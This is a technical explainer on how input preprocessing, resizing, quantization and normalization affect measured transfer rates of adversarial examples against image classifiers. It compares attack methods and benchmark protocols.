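# Preprocessing, Resolution and Quantization Mismatches in Measuring Adversarial Transfer

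## How an image travels from the attacker to the victim's classifier

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine learning model misclassifies it. For an image classifier, the alteration, called a perturbation, is a pattern of small changes to pixel values, often too faint for a person to see. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) traced the effect to simple arithmetic. If a model computes a weighted sum of n inputs, and the weights have an average magnitude of m, then raising each input that has a positive weight by a tiny amount ε and lowering each input that has a negative weight by the same amount increases the sum by εmn. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so many invisible changes can add up to a large change in the output.

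Adversarial examples also transfer between models. An image that fools one classifier often fools others with a different architecture or different training data. An attacker therefore doesn't need the weights of the model under attack. They can compute the perturbation on a surrogate model, whose weights they have, and submit the resulting image to the victim model, which someone else trained separately. Researchers imitate this attack to estimate how vulnerable the victim is. They usually report a transfer rate, the share of adversarial images made on the surrogate that the victim misclassifies.

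Before the image reaches the victim's first layer, an input pipeline decodes it, resizes it, crops it, and then scales and normalizes its values. Most of these operations change the pixel values that the attacker chose, so the perturbation that reaches the victim's network may differ from the one that fooled the surrogate. A transfer rate therefore depends on both the victim's weights and the input pipeline.

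### The budget and the transfer rate

An ordinary digital image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and one step on that scale is called a level. The attacker's budget, written ε, is the largest change allowed to any single value. With a budget of 8 levels, or 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, the attacker may raise or lower every value by up to 8 levels. The budget is a bound on the L∞ norm of the perturbation, which is the size of its largest entry. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, allow 16 levels in their benchmark of transfer attacks, while Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, allow 8.

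For a set A of adversarial images, Wang and colleagues compute the rate as

$$\text{transfer rate} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x_i^{adv}\in A} \mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i^{adv}) \neq y_i\big],$$

where f is the victim, y is the true label, and the bracket equals 1 when the victim is wrong and 0 when it is right.

Even with an unchanged pipeline, the transfer rate depends on which images go into A, the set over which it is computed. Suppose the victim misclassifies 100 of 1,000 photographs before an attack, and those 100 plus another 300 afterwards. Over all 1,000 images, the rate is 40%. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) counts only images that the victim classified correctly when clean, to separate failures caused by the attack from existing errors. This gives 300 out of 900, or 33%. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*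 (2020) counts only examples that fool the surrogate. If 800 images do so, and 380 of them also fool the victim, the rate is 47.5%.

### Attacks that work within a fixed budget

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, needs a single gradient calculation:

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big).$$

J is the loss, the measure of error that the surrogate was trained to minimize. Its gradient gives the direction to move each pixel value to increase the error. The method uses only the gradient's sign and moves each value by the whole budget in that direction.

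I-FGSM repeats the step. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, who called it the basic iterative method, took small steps of size α, recomputed the gradient after each one, and clipped the result so that no value strayed more than ε from the original. MI-FGSM adds momentum. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, replaced the current gradient with a running total,

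$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t^{adv},y)}{\lVert\nabla_x J(x_t^{adv},y)\rVert_1},$$

and stepped along the sign of $g_{t+1}$. The decay factor μ sets how much of the past survives, and with μ = 0 the attack is I-FGSM again.

Wang and colleagues ran all three from a ResNet-50 surrogate, a widely used convolutional network, with a budget of 16 levels. The iterated attacks took ten steps of 1.6 levels each. The success rates, in percent, were:

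| Attack | ResNet-50 (the surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 |
| I-FGSM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 |

I-FGSM fools the surrogate almost every time, but its adversarial images transfer worse than those from single-step FGSM. Dong and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. They argue that the iterations greedily follow the surrogate's gradient into a poor local maximum that other models do not share, and that momentum steadies the direction enough to avoid some of these maxima.

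The step size also matters because it can produce pixel values that an 8-bit image cannot store. A pixel that takes seven steps of 1.6 levels up and three down ends 6.4 levels from its original value, but an 8-bit image stores only whole levels. *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (2020) treats this as a general problem, since attack output mapped back to the 0–255 range can include fractions. Saving it as an ordinary image therefore requires quantization, which replaces each continuous value with a nearby allowed one.

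### Attacks that look for the smallest change

Another family of attacks has no budget to fill. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, set the two goals side by side. A fixed-budget attack solves

$$\min_\delta P(y_{true}\mid x+\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon,$$

which is to say that it does as much damage as it can within the limit. A smallest-change attack solves

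$$\min_\delta \lVert\delta\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad \arg\max_j P(y_j\mid x+\delta)\neq y_{true},$$

and stops once the classifier's answer has barely changed. These attacks often measure size by the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

The constraint on the classifier's output is hard to optimize directly. The Carlini-Wagner attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), turns it into a penalty and minimizes $\lVert\delta\rVert_p + c\,f(x+\delta)$, where $f$ is at most zero exactly when the attack succeeds. The attack uses binary search to find a small constant $c$ that still gives success. DDN, an attack by Rony and colleagues, avoids this search. At each iteration, it takes a gradient step and then rescales the perturbation to a set length. It shrinks that length by 5% if the image already fools the model and increases it by 5%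 otherwise, which keeps the image near the boundary between two classes. DDN keeps the shortest successful perturbation it finds.

Carlini-Wagner and DDN perturbations are tiny. On ImageNet, Rony and colleagues report a mean L2 norm of 0.47 for Carlini-Wagner and 0.36 for the longest run of DDN, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. Their images had 299 by 299 pixels and three colour channels, so a norm of 0.36 is a root-mean-square change of about 0.18 of an 8-bit level. An FGSM perturbation of 16 levels on the same image has an L2 norm of about 32, which is about 90 times as large.

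A change that small leaves almost no margin. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) observes that distortions in this range are so slight that quantization alters them considerably. To account for this, Rony and colleagues rounded DDN's images to 256 levels inside every iteration. A fixed-budget attack, by contrast, keeps raising the loss after the surrogate's prediction has flipped, so it usually has some margin. The Carlini-Wagner attack can get a similar margin through a confidence setting, κ, but this makes the perturbation larger.

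### From file to network

Consider one photograph, a JPEG file 500 pixels wide and 375 high, on its way into ResNet-50. PyTorch's *resnet50* page, part of the documentation of a widely used software library, lists the operations for the older of its two sets of weights. With the decoding put in front, the route is:

JPEG file → 8-bit array, 500 × 375 → resized array, 341 × 256 → centre crop, 224 × 224 → values between 0 and 1 → normalized values → network

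The decoder turns the compressed file into an array of whole numbers from 0 to 255, three for each pixel. Bilinear interpolation then resizes the image so that its shorter side is 256 pixels, computing each new pixel as a weighted average of old neighbours. The crop keeps the central square and discards a little over 40% of the resized picture. Division by 255 scales the values to between 0 and 1. Normalization then subtracts a mean from each colour channel and divides by a standard deviation. For red these are 0.485 and 0.229, so a red value of 128 becomes 0.502 after scaling and about 0.074 after normalization.

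Attacks commonly start partway through this pipeline. Wang and colleagues, for instance, resize every image to 224 by 224 and compute the perturbation on that array. An evaluator can then test the result in two ways. Tensor evaluation passes the attack's floating-point output to the victim without saving it as an image. File evaluation saves the output as an image file, loads it, and runs it through the victim's full pipeline. For a victim like the one above, file evaluation enlarges the 224-pixel image to 256 pixels and crops it back to 224. This stretches the perturbation by a seventh in each dimension and cuts off nearly a quarter of its area.

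The attacker also cannot reliably infer the victim's preprocessing from the model's architecture. For newer weights of the same ResNet-50, PyTorch resizes images to 232 pixels instead of 256 before the same crop. Hugging Face's *Model card for resnet50.ra_in1k* describes another ResNet-50, trained on 224×224 images but tested on 288×288 images. A configuration file on Hugging Face for a closely related model, ResNetV2-50, specifies bicubic interpolation (which draws on a wider neighbourhood of pixels), a crop ratio of 0.95, and a mean and standard deviation of 0.5 in every channel, so the red value of 128 becomes 0.004. PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights* states that there is no standard preprocessing procedure, because the right one depends on how the model was trained.

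The attacker's and victim's pipelines can differ at every step. The image may have been recompressed as a JPEG after the attack, or the attacker may never have rounded the pixel values. The two pipelines may also use different image sizes, interpolation methods, crops and normalization constants.

### Fine patterns and coarse ones

Whether a perturbation survives these operations depends on its shape as well as its size. Suppose one perturbation adds 8 levels to every pixel, while another alternates between +8 and −8 from pixel to pixel, like a checkerboard. They have the same L∞ and L2 norms, and rounding to whole levels changes neither. But halving the image's width and height by averaging each two-by-two block leaves the first at 8 and reduces the second to zero, because each block of the checkerboard contains two pixels at +8 and two at −8.

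This difference is called spatial frequency, which measures how rapidly values alternate across the image. The checkerboard has the highest frequency that a pixel grid can hold, and the inside of the flat patch has a frequency of zero. Any real perturbation mixes frequencies, but *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), summarizing earlier work, notes that attacks on pixel values typically exploit high-frequency features and are therefore sensitive to resizing, cropping and interpolation. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) tested cropping with rescaling, coarser rounding and JPEG compression as defences. An ordinary pipeline contains milder versions of the same operations, even if they aren't intended as defences.

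### The destruction rate

To measure what a transformation does to adversarial images, Kurakin and colleagues introduced the destruction rate, the share of working adversarial images that stop working after the transformation. Let C(X, y) equal 1 if the model classifies image X correctly as y and 0 otherwise, let $\overline{C}$ be 1 − C, and let T be the transformation. Then

$$d = \frac{\sum_{k} C(X^k,y^k)\;\overline{C}(X^k_{adv},y^k)\;C(T(X^k_{adv}),y^k)}{\sum_{k} C(X^k,y^k)\;\overline{C}(X^k_{adv},y^k)}.$$

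The denominator is the number of images that the model classified correctly when clean and incorrectly after the attack. The numerator is the number of those images that the model classifies correctly again after T is applied. If 500 attacks work and 100 of them fail after compression, d is 20%.

Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images on paper, photographed the sheets with a phone, and showed the photographs to the same Inception-v3 network on which they had computed the attacks. Because the network was the same, the losses came from the transformation alone. With pixel changes of up to 16 levels, the destruction rate, which is the share of adversarial images no longer misclassified after the transformation, was 12.5% for the one-step attack, 40.4% for the basic iterative attack, and 72.2% for an iterative variant that steers the image towards the class the model gives the lowest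 probability. Each figure rests on only 102 images, but simulated transformations of 1,000 images gave the same ranking. Changes of brightness and contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the one-step and basic iterative examples, while blur, noise and JPEG encoding could destroy 80 to 90% of the iterative ones. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative methods find subtler patterns, which a transformation breaks more easily.

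The formula counts an adversarial image as surviving T if it is still misclassified afterward, even if T alone would have caused the clean photograph to be misclassified. Such images were a non-negligible group in the printing experiment. In the one-step test, accuracy on clean images fell from 85.3% to 79.8% after they were printed and photographed with a phone. A low destruction rate can therefore mean that the perturbation is robust or that the transformation makes the classifier less accurate.

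### Mismatch as a confound

Transfer experiments usually study the effect of changing the model, but the pipeline changes with it. This makes the pipeline a confound, a second cause that varies with the one under study, so it is unclear which one produced the result. Mamede and colleagues describe a case from research on deepfake detectors, which are classifiers that separate real faces from manipulated ones. An earlier team had measured transfer among four complete detection systems, but architecture, face extraction, preprocessing and training augmentation all varied together, so the differences in transfer could not be attributed to any one of them. One remedy is a same-weights control, which tests the adversarial images on the surrogate's own weights using the victim's pipeline. Since the weights have not changed, any loss of attack success is due to the pipeline alone.

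A mismatch can lower the measured transfer rate by damaging the perturbation. When Li and colleagues attacked a range of victims with I-FGSM images made on a ResNet-50, adding the victims' default preprocessing raised their average accuracy from 86.16% to 87.79%. Every victim had classified the clean versions of the selected photographs correctly, so the transfer rate fell from about 13.8% to 12.2%, a loss of more than a tenth of the apparent successes. Some of those may not have been real successes, if leaving out the preprocessing made a few victims misclassify images they would otherwise have recognized.

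A preprocessing mismatch can also raise the measured transfer rate. PyTorch warns that the wrong preprocessing can reduce a model's accuracy. Suppose it makes a victim misclassify 15% of clean photographs instead of 5%, and the perturbation has no effect. A transfer rate computed over all images will still be 15%. The calculation excludes these errors if it covers only images that the victim classifies correctly when clean, using the same faulty pipeline.

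Both effects can appear in one experiment. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) applied JPEG compression of increasing strength to adversarial images before testing three detectors on them. Light compression, at quality 90, helped the detectors slightly because it distorted the perturbation. As compression increased, its harm to the detectors outweighed this benefit.

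## Choosing whether the attacker supplies a tensor or an image file

Before running a transfer experiment, an evaluator has to decide whether the attacker supplies a tensor or an image file. Suppose 60 of 100 adversarial images fool the victim as floating-point arrays, but only 50 still do after the evaluator saves them as files and the victim's pipeline resizes them. An attacker who can feed arrays directly into the network has a success rate of 60%, so reporting 50% would be a measurement error. If the attacker can only upload an image file, 50% is the correct rate, because the other ten attacks would have failed in practice.

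### The dispute over floating-point inputs

In 2017 the machine learning conference NIPS hosted a contest in which teams attacked and defended image classifiers. The organizers' report describes an attacker with direct access to the model's input data: "the adversary can choose specific float32 values as input for the model." A float32 is a 32-bit floating-point number, which can hold many values between one pixel level and the next. As a real-world example, the organizers suggested an attacker who uploads a PNG file designed to make a web service read it incorrectly.

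Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?*, quote this passage and call it a misconception. They accept that an attacker who knows everything about a model can build a copy and feed it any numbers they like. But the attacker only uses the copy to prepare the attack. The target is the same classifier running on someone else's machine, where the attacker has no such access. An attacker with the source code of a social network's image tagger, for example, still has to post the picture in a format that the site can read.

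Bonnet and colleagues dispute the argument that attackers can supply floating-point inputs because neural networks take floating-point numbers anyway. They point out that dividing a whole number from 0 to 255 by 255 changes how the computer stores it, but a real photograph can still produce only 256 values. Resizing does create values in between, but it happens inside the classifier, after the attacker has submitted the image. They regard the malformed PNG as an attack on the software that decodes files, against which programmers have established precautions. They also ask why an attacker who can inject any number should have to stay between 0 and 1, a limit that researchers in this field routinely enforce.

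A defender could block most published attacks by checking whether the input values fall on quantization levels. Defence evaluations usually measure accuracy on clean images, which pass that check, and robustness on attacked images, which fail it. The check would therefore look like an excellent defence, although an attacker could get around it by saving the image to a file.

Bonnet and colleagues reviewed 25 papers on adversarial attacks from two 2019 computer vision conferences, which they name as CVPR and ECCV. (ECCV did not meet that year, so they probably meant ICCV.) In 22 of the papers (88%), the attack produced a matrix of continuous values instead of an image. Two of the other three dealt with physical attacks, in which the attacker prints a patch or shows a pattern on a screen to confuse a self-driving car or a surveillance camera. The third introduced DDN, which can round the image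 at every iteration. The 22 papers did contain pictures of adversarial examples, but publishing those pictures required quantizing them, so the printed versions may no longer fool a model.

The survey shows how researchers defined their attacks, but not how much success they would have lost by saving the results as image files. Some attacks would have lost none. Bonnet and colleagues point out that FGSM turns an 8-bit photograph into another valid 8-bit image whenever the budget is a whole number of levels. The same holds for an iterative attack that starts from an 8-bit photograph and moves by whole levels. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives this as one reason for using only the sign of the gradient, but the step size must also be a whole number of levels. Li and colleagues meet this condition by using steps of one level for their L∞ attacks,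 while the 1.6-level steps that Wang and colleagues use produce fractional values. Attacks that follow the gradient's actual values, including the L2 attacks that Li and colleagues also test, generally produce values between levels. So does any attack on a photograph that the evaluator has first resized in floating-point arithmetic, because the starting values are already fractional.

Bonnet and colleagues considered attackers with full knowledge of the classifier, but their argument about access applies more strongly to transfer attacks. An attacker resorts to a surrogate because they cannot access the victim model's internals, so it would be strange to let them set that model's input values to seven significant digits.

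### The case for tensor evaluation

Some transfer experiments are meant to help researchers understand how models differ, rather than to predict what will happen to an upload. Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023), who point out this use in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, tested adversarial images on 18 networks of four kinds: convolutional networks; vision transformers, which treat an image as a list of patches; spiking networks, whose units send discrete pulses; and dynamic networks, which process smaller and smaller regions of the image until the prediction is confident enough. Giving every network the same array removes the input pipeline as a confound in such a comparison.

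Supplying a tensor removes preprocessing differences only if all the networks accept the same array. Yu and colleagues resized their images to each model's input size, which was 299 pixels for Inception-v3 and 224 for all the others. With PGD, an iterative attack much like I-FGSM, images made on a ResNet-50 fooled VGG-16 in 40.9% of cases and Inception-v3 in only 12.2%. Yu and colleagues conjecture that Inception-v3 resists because of its factorized convolutions, which replace large filters with combinations of smaller ones. But it was also the only victim with a different input size, so the resizing could also explain the result. Wang and colleagues resized every image to 224 pixels, and Inception-v3 was again the hardest of their convolutional victims to fool with I-FGSM. This supports the architectural explanation, although Inception-v3 was not designed for 224-pixel images, and that mismatch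 could also have affected the result.

Tensor evaluation can also serve as a worst case, because it does not depend on a particular file format or interpolation method to hinder the attacker. Relying on those obstacles is risky, since an attacker may be able to overcome them. For example, ordinary rounding ruins many small perturbations, but Bonnet and colleagues developed a procedure that uses the classifier's gradient to decide whether to round each pixel up or down, so that the saved image remains adversarial.

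This argument is weaker for transfer attacks because the procedure needs the gradient of the model under attack, and the attacker has only the surrogate's. The attacker can make sure that the saved file still fools the surrogate, but not that it fools the victim. Although tensor evaluation assumes the best possible access for the attacker, the tensor rate is not a strict upper limit. The victim's pipeline may itself cause errors, as with the clean photographs that became unrecognizable in the printing experiment, and an attacker who designs the perturbation to survive resizing may do better on files than an ordinary attack does on tensors.

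Zhao and colleagues give a third reason for leaving the pipeline out. They classify input preprocessing as a defence and test defences separately, so they do not preprocess adversarial images in their main tests. Three of these defences work on the input: one reduces the number of pixel levels, one replaces some pixels with their neighbours, and one resizes and pads the image at random. PGD images made on a ResNet-50 had success rates of 100%, 100% and 98.2% against them. The same attack fooled an undefended DenseNet-121, also a convolutional network, only 79.6% of the time. This suggests that the network behind the three defences was the ResNet-50 itself. If so, the results show that a perturbation of up to 16 levels can survive mild processing when it is tested on its own surrogate, but not that it would survive equally well on a victim that it only just fools.

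Separating networks from defences makes the results easier to interpret, but resizing and cropping are hard to classify as defences. An operator can choose whether to add random padding for protection, but has to fit a 500-pixel photograph to a classifier's 224-pixel input whether or not anyone is attacking. Li and colleagues likewise argue that deployed models usually come with preprocessing, so testing them without it can make them look more vulnerable than they are.

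### How four benchmarks test the victim

Benchmarks for comparing attacks show the same disagreement. TA-Bench, by Li and colleagues, puts each victim behind its official preprocessing pipeline, while the others mostly omit that pipeline or describe it in less detail.

| | Li and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
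| L∞ budget, in levels | 8 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Basic iterative attack | 100 steps of 1 level | 10 steps of 1.6 levels | run for enough steps to converge | 40 steps of 2 levels |
| Image preparation | each victim's official pipeline, applied after the attack | all images resized from 299 to 224 pixels | originals resized and cropped to 299 pixels for Inception-v3 and 224 for the rest; no preprocessing after the attack | images resized to each model's input size |
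| Reported measure | victim's accuracy | errors as a share of all adversarial images | errors as a share of all adversarial images | errors as a share of the images that fool the surrogate |

In TA-Bench, the attacker knows only what data the victim was trained on, not its architecture, weights or preprocessing. The evaluator applies the victim's preprocessing to the finished adversarial image, which for a ResNet-50 means the 256-pixel resize and 224-pixel crop described earlier. Li and colleagues adopted this rule after finding that earlier researchers had often fed adversarial images directly into the victim or had only resized them to fit. The change slightly lowered the attacks' measured success, as the I-FGSM figures in the previous section showed.

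An evaluator can follow the victim's pipeline without saving the adversarial image to a file. Resizing and cropping an unrounded array includes the loss from resizing but not the loss from quantization. Leaving out quantization makes no difference if the attack starts from an 8-bit photograph and changes pixels by whole levels. It might matter for the L2 attacks, so an evaluator who wants to model an upload should include the saving step.

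TA-Bench reports the victim's accuracy instead of a transfer rate because adding a victim later could otherwise mean choosing new images and repeating the attacks. A fair transfer rate requires images that every victim classifies correctly before the attack. Li and colleagues planned to publish the filenames of their 5,000 images so that others could test new methods on the same set.

Wang and colleagues use an older dataset, usually called the ImageNet-compatible dataset. It comes from the NIPS 2017 contest, whose organizers supplied 1,000 development images, each with a true label and a target label (the class that a targeted attack tries to make the model report). The images measure 299 by 299 pixels, the input size of Inception-v3. Wang and colleagues cite the 2012 AlexNet paper as the dataset's source, but that paper does not describe where these 1,000 images came from.

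Because of that inherited size, the order of resizing and attacking matters. Wang and colleagues resize the photographs to 224 pixels before attacking them, so the resizing doesn't shrink the perturbation. Another evaluator could attack the original 299-pixel images on Inception-v3 and let a ResNet-50 victim's preprocessing reduce them to 224 pixels, which would shrink the perturbation by a quarter in each dimension. Both would report results on the same dataset and could name the same two image sizes.

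Wang and colleagues observe that several studies test floating-point images, although attackers in practice usually submit saved ones, and they advise storing the images as PNG or JPEG before measuring transfer. An evaluator who follows this advice should report which format they used, because PNG preserves integer pixel values exactly, while JPEG compression can change them.

They also recommend the newer pretrained weights for ResNet models in PyTorch's image library, because these are more robust. In a benchmark that follows official pipelines, switching to the newer ResNet-50 weights also changes the preprocessing, because they come with a different resize. If a report gives only the name "ResNet-50", readers can't tell which weights or preprocessing were used.

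The remaining differences concern which errors count. Zhao and colleagues selected photographs that their four convolutional networks classified correctly, but their vision transformer got only 94.7% of the clean images right. PGD images from the ResNet-50 had a success rate of 21.2% on this transformer. Since the formula counts every misclassification, up to 5.3 percentage points of the 21.2% could be errors the transformer makes without any attack.

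Yu and colleagues count only images that fool the surrogate, and they chose photographs that all seven of their surrogates classified correctly. They did not use the other eleven victims to select photographs, so the success rate can include those victims' ordinary mistakes. They also propose a stricter score, under which an image succeeds only if it fools every victim. Under that score, if one victim's resizing removes the perturbation, the image counts as a failure even if it fools the other 17.

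Protocols that look alike can still give different results. Zhao and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both made PGD images on a ResNet-50, allowed perturbations of up to 16 levels, and tested DenseNet-121 at 224 pixels. Zhao and colleagues measured a success rate of 79.6%, while Yu and colleagues measured 49.0%. Differences in photographs, pretrained weights, step sizes, numbers of iterations, or preprocessing details not shown in the table above could each account for part of the gap.

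### What to look for in the released code

Code can show whether the attacker supplies a tensor or an image file when the description of the protocol leaves this open. An early version of the instructions for *TransferAttack*, the code distributed by Wang, Yin and colleagues, splits the experiment into two commands. The first runs an attack, MI-FGSM on a ResNet-18, and saves the resulting images to a folder. The second evaluates the saved images. The victim model therefore receives images that have been saved and reloaded, which is consistent with the later advice to save before testing.

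The instructions do not specify the file format, the image size or the normalization, so an evaluator has to look for these in the source files. The function that saves the images may round fractional values to the nearest level, or it may drop the fraction, which turns a change of 6.9 levels into 6. The function that loads the images may resize them again. Normalization may happen during loading or in a layer wrapped around the model, so someone adding a new victim model can easily apply it twice or not at all.

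The early instructions and the 2026 paper also describe different experiments. In the instructions, the surrogate is a ResNet-18 and the 1,000 photographs come from the ImageNet validation set, one for each class. The developers chose images that all their models classified correctly or, where a class had none, one that most of the models got right. In the paper, the default surrogate is a ResNet-50 and the photographs are the 299-pixel ImageNet-compatible images. MI-FGSM fools Swin, a vision transformer, 42.5% of the time in the early results and 28.1% in the paper. The instructions list the paper as forthcoming, so the difference looks like a change of protocol rather than a mistake in either document. But both sets of results go by the name *TransferAttack*, so anyone who quotes a rate from it should give the version, the image set and the surrogate.

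### Matching the evaluation to the attacker

The choice between a tensor and an image file depends on what the attacker can access. Sometimes the evaluator can't access the pipeline either. For example, Zhao and colleagues included Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service, among the systems they attacked. When a service hides its preprocessing, submitting a file is the only realistic test. The table lists the main cases. A study can use more than one row if it reports the results separately.

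| What the attacker can do | Evaluation | Claim that the result can support |
|---|---|---|
| Write values directly into the network, or no real attacker is assumed because the aim is to compare models | Tensor evaluation at one common image size, with each network's correct normalization | The perturbation transfers from one network to the other when the pipeline does not interfere |
| Pass an unrounded array to the victim's preprocessing code | Array sent through the victim's official resizing, cropping and normalization | The perturbation transfers despite the victim's preprocessing; the result does not cover loss from saving |
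| Upload a file without knowing the victim's pipeline | File evaluation, with the format stated and the official pipeline in full | This share of uploaded files fools this model as configured |
| Upload a file after learning the victim's pipeline | Attack designed to survive that pipeline, followed by file evaluation | The model is vulnerable to a better-informed attacker; the result is closer to a worst case for deployment |
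| Upload a file to a service that hides its pipeline | Clean and adversarial files submitted to the service itself | This share of files fooled the service on the test date; the result cannot separate the network from its preprocessing |
| Make the decoder misread a malformed file | Security test of the decoding software | The software that loads images has a flaw; the result is not a transfer rate |

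## Matching normalization, pixel range and channel order

Whether an image is passed as a tensor or loaded from a file, its values must reach the victim's first layer on the same scale and in the same colour channel order as in the victim's training. Pretrained models differ in these conventions, and using the wrong one often raises no error. The victim still returns a class for every image, and the evaluator still gets a transfer rate.

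### Which models use which convention

TensorFlow's *preprocess input* page describes three modes for preparing images for the pretrained models in Keras, a deep learning library. Each mode starts from pixel values between 0 and 255. The "torch" mode scales and normalizes pixels as in the earlier ResNet-50 example, with constants from ImageNet, the photograph collection used to train most pretrained classifiers. For red, green and blue, PyTorch gives means of 0.485, 0.456 and 0.406 and standard deviations of 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225. The "tf" mode scales the values to between −1 and 1, which is the same as using a mean and standard deviation of 0.5 in every channel. The "caffe" mode, named after an early deep learning framework, reverses the channel order from red-green-blue (RGB) to blue-green-red (BGR) and subtracts the ImageNet means without rescaling. On the 0–255 scale, those means are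 123.68 for red, 116.779 for green and 103.939 for blue.

The table shows how each convention represents the red channel. The last column gives the largest real change an attack can make if its code applies a budget of 8/255 to values already in that form.

| Convention | Black and white | Size of an 8-level change | Real change under a budget of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1, not normalized | 0 and 1 | 0.031 | 8 levels |
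| ImageNet mean and deviation | −2.12 and 2.25 | 0.137 | 1.8 levels |
| −1 to 1 | −1 and 1 | 0.063 | 4 levels |
| Caffe-style | −123.68 and 131.32 | 8 | 0.03 levels |

Models with the same architecture can require different preprocessing. Keras's ResNet50 uses the Caffe style, according to TensorFlow, while the ResNet-50 in torchvision, PyTorch's image library, uses the ImageNet mean and standard deviation. According to older PyTorch documentation, all of torchvision's pretrained models used the same normalization. Under the current documentation, users should apply the transforms that come with each set of weights, available through `weights.transforms()`.

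In timm, a library of image models that Hugging Face documents, the normalization convention varies by model. The configuration files for a small vision transformer and a larger one with 384-pixel inputs specify a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, which differ from the values for torchvision's ResNet-50. Hugging Face's *Data* page shows that timm's preprocessing function, `create_transform`, uses the ImageNet constants unless the caller supplies others. An evaluator who calls it without the model's configuration will therefore normalize inputs to these transformers incorrectly. The example code in Hugging Face's *vit_base_patch16_224.augreg2_in21k_ft_in1k* avoids this error by reading the model's configuration first.

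Transfer benchmarks often combine models from different families. Wang and colleagues, for example, attack four convolutional networks and four vision transformers. Their list of neglected evaluation problems does not mention normalization.

### What the wrong constants do

Suppose a vision transformer needs values between −1 and 1, but the evaluator normalizes with the ImageNet constants. If z is the red value that the network should receive, it receives

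$$z' = \frac{(0.5z + 0.5) - 0.485}{0.229} \approx 2.18z + 0.07.$$

The error stretches both the photograph's contrast and the perturbation by a factor of about 2.2, so a change of 8 levels reaches the network as 17.5 levels. It also makes the photograph very slightly brighter. The perturbation is no larger relative to the photograph, but the photograph now has values outside the range the network was trained on, with black at −143 levels and white at 414 on the network's scale.

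The opposite mistake reduces contrast. If a torchvision ResNet-50 receives values between −1 and 1, the input is equivalent to a washed-out photograph whose red values run only from 65 to 182. A change of 8 levels shrinks to 3.7.

Either mistake can raise the measured transfer rate by making the victim misclassify clean photographs. The effect on the perturbation itself is harder to predict. Kurakin and colleagues found low destruction rates for brightness and contrast changes, which suggests that a perturbation can survive moderately wrong constants, but this may not hold for a 2.2-fold change or a separately trained victim. No published experiment appears to have isolated the effect of the victim's normalization on a transfer rate, so evaluators can rely only on this arithmetic.

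Pixel-range errors are more drastic. Keras's preprocessing functions take values between 0 and 255. If the evaluator passes values between 0 and 1 to the Caffe-style function, every red value will be between −123.68 and −122.68, and the victim model will receive an almost black image. The transfer rate will then be close to 100% regardless of the attack.

Swapping the red and blue channels leaves shapes intact, so the victim model may still recognize many photographs. But the swap applies the perturbation computed for red to the blue channel and vice versa. It changes neither the L∞ nor the L2 norm of the perturbation, so measuring those norms won't reveal it. With Caffe-style preprocessing, the swap also causes the wrong channel means to be subtracted, which shifts red and blue by about 20 levels in opposite directions.

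### Normalizing twice, or not at all

Some models contain a conversion step of their own. In torchvision, the pretrained Inception-v3 uses weights from Google that need values between −1 and 1. To let users treat it like the other models, torchvision takes ImageNet-normalized input and converts it inside the network. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.inception* shows that the red channel becomes

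$$z_{\text{new}} = \frac{0.229}{0.5}\,z + \frac{0.485-0.5}{0.5} = 0.458z - 0.03.$$

This maps −2.12 to −1 and 2.25 to 1, so the evaluator still has to normalize the image before passing it in. In a thread on PyTorch's forum, *Imagenet example with inception v3*, a user mistakenly concluded that the model's internal step made outside normalization unnecessary. Without outside normalization, an image with values from 0 to 1 would enter the network between −0.03 and 0.43, with less than a quarter of its normal contrast.

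In another thread, *Correct pre-processing for pretrained GoogLeNet*, a user worried that using both steps would normalize the image twice. In *Timm models default_cfg*, a user asked whether a timm model resizes and normalizes images automatically. These threads show that the design confuses people, but not how often the confusion affects published results.

Double normalization happens when the data loader applies the ImageNet constants and a wrapper around the model applies them again. In the red channel, black then becomes −11.4 and white becomes 7.7, which is more than four times the contrast that normalizing once would give.

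### Converting the budget

Normalization also changes what a budget means. Because z = (x − m)/s, where m is the mean and s the deviation, a change in x becomes 1/s times as large in z. A budget of ε levels therefore corresponds to

$$\epsilon_z = \frac{\epsilon}{255\,s}.$$

In normalized units, a budget of 8 pixel levels is 0.137 in red, 0.140 in green and 0.139 in blue. If the attack instead adds 8/255, or 0.031, to the normalized values, it changes each pixel by only about 1.8 levels, less than a quarter of the reported budget.

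The mistake can't be detected from the direction of the attack, because it changes only the size of the step. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to x is the gradient with respect to z divided by s. Since s is positive, both gradients have the same sign, so FGSM moves every pixel in the same direction in either space.

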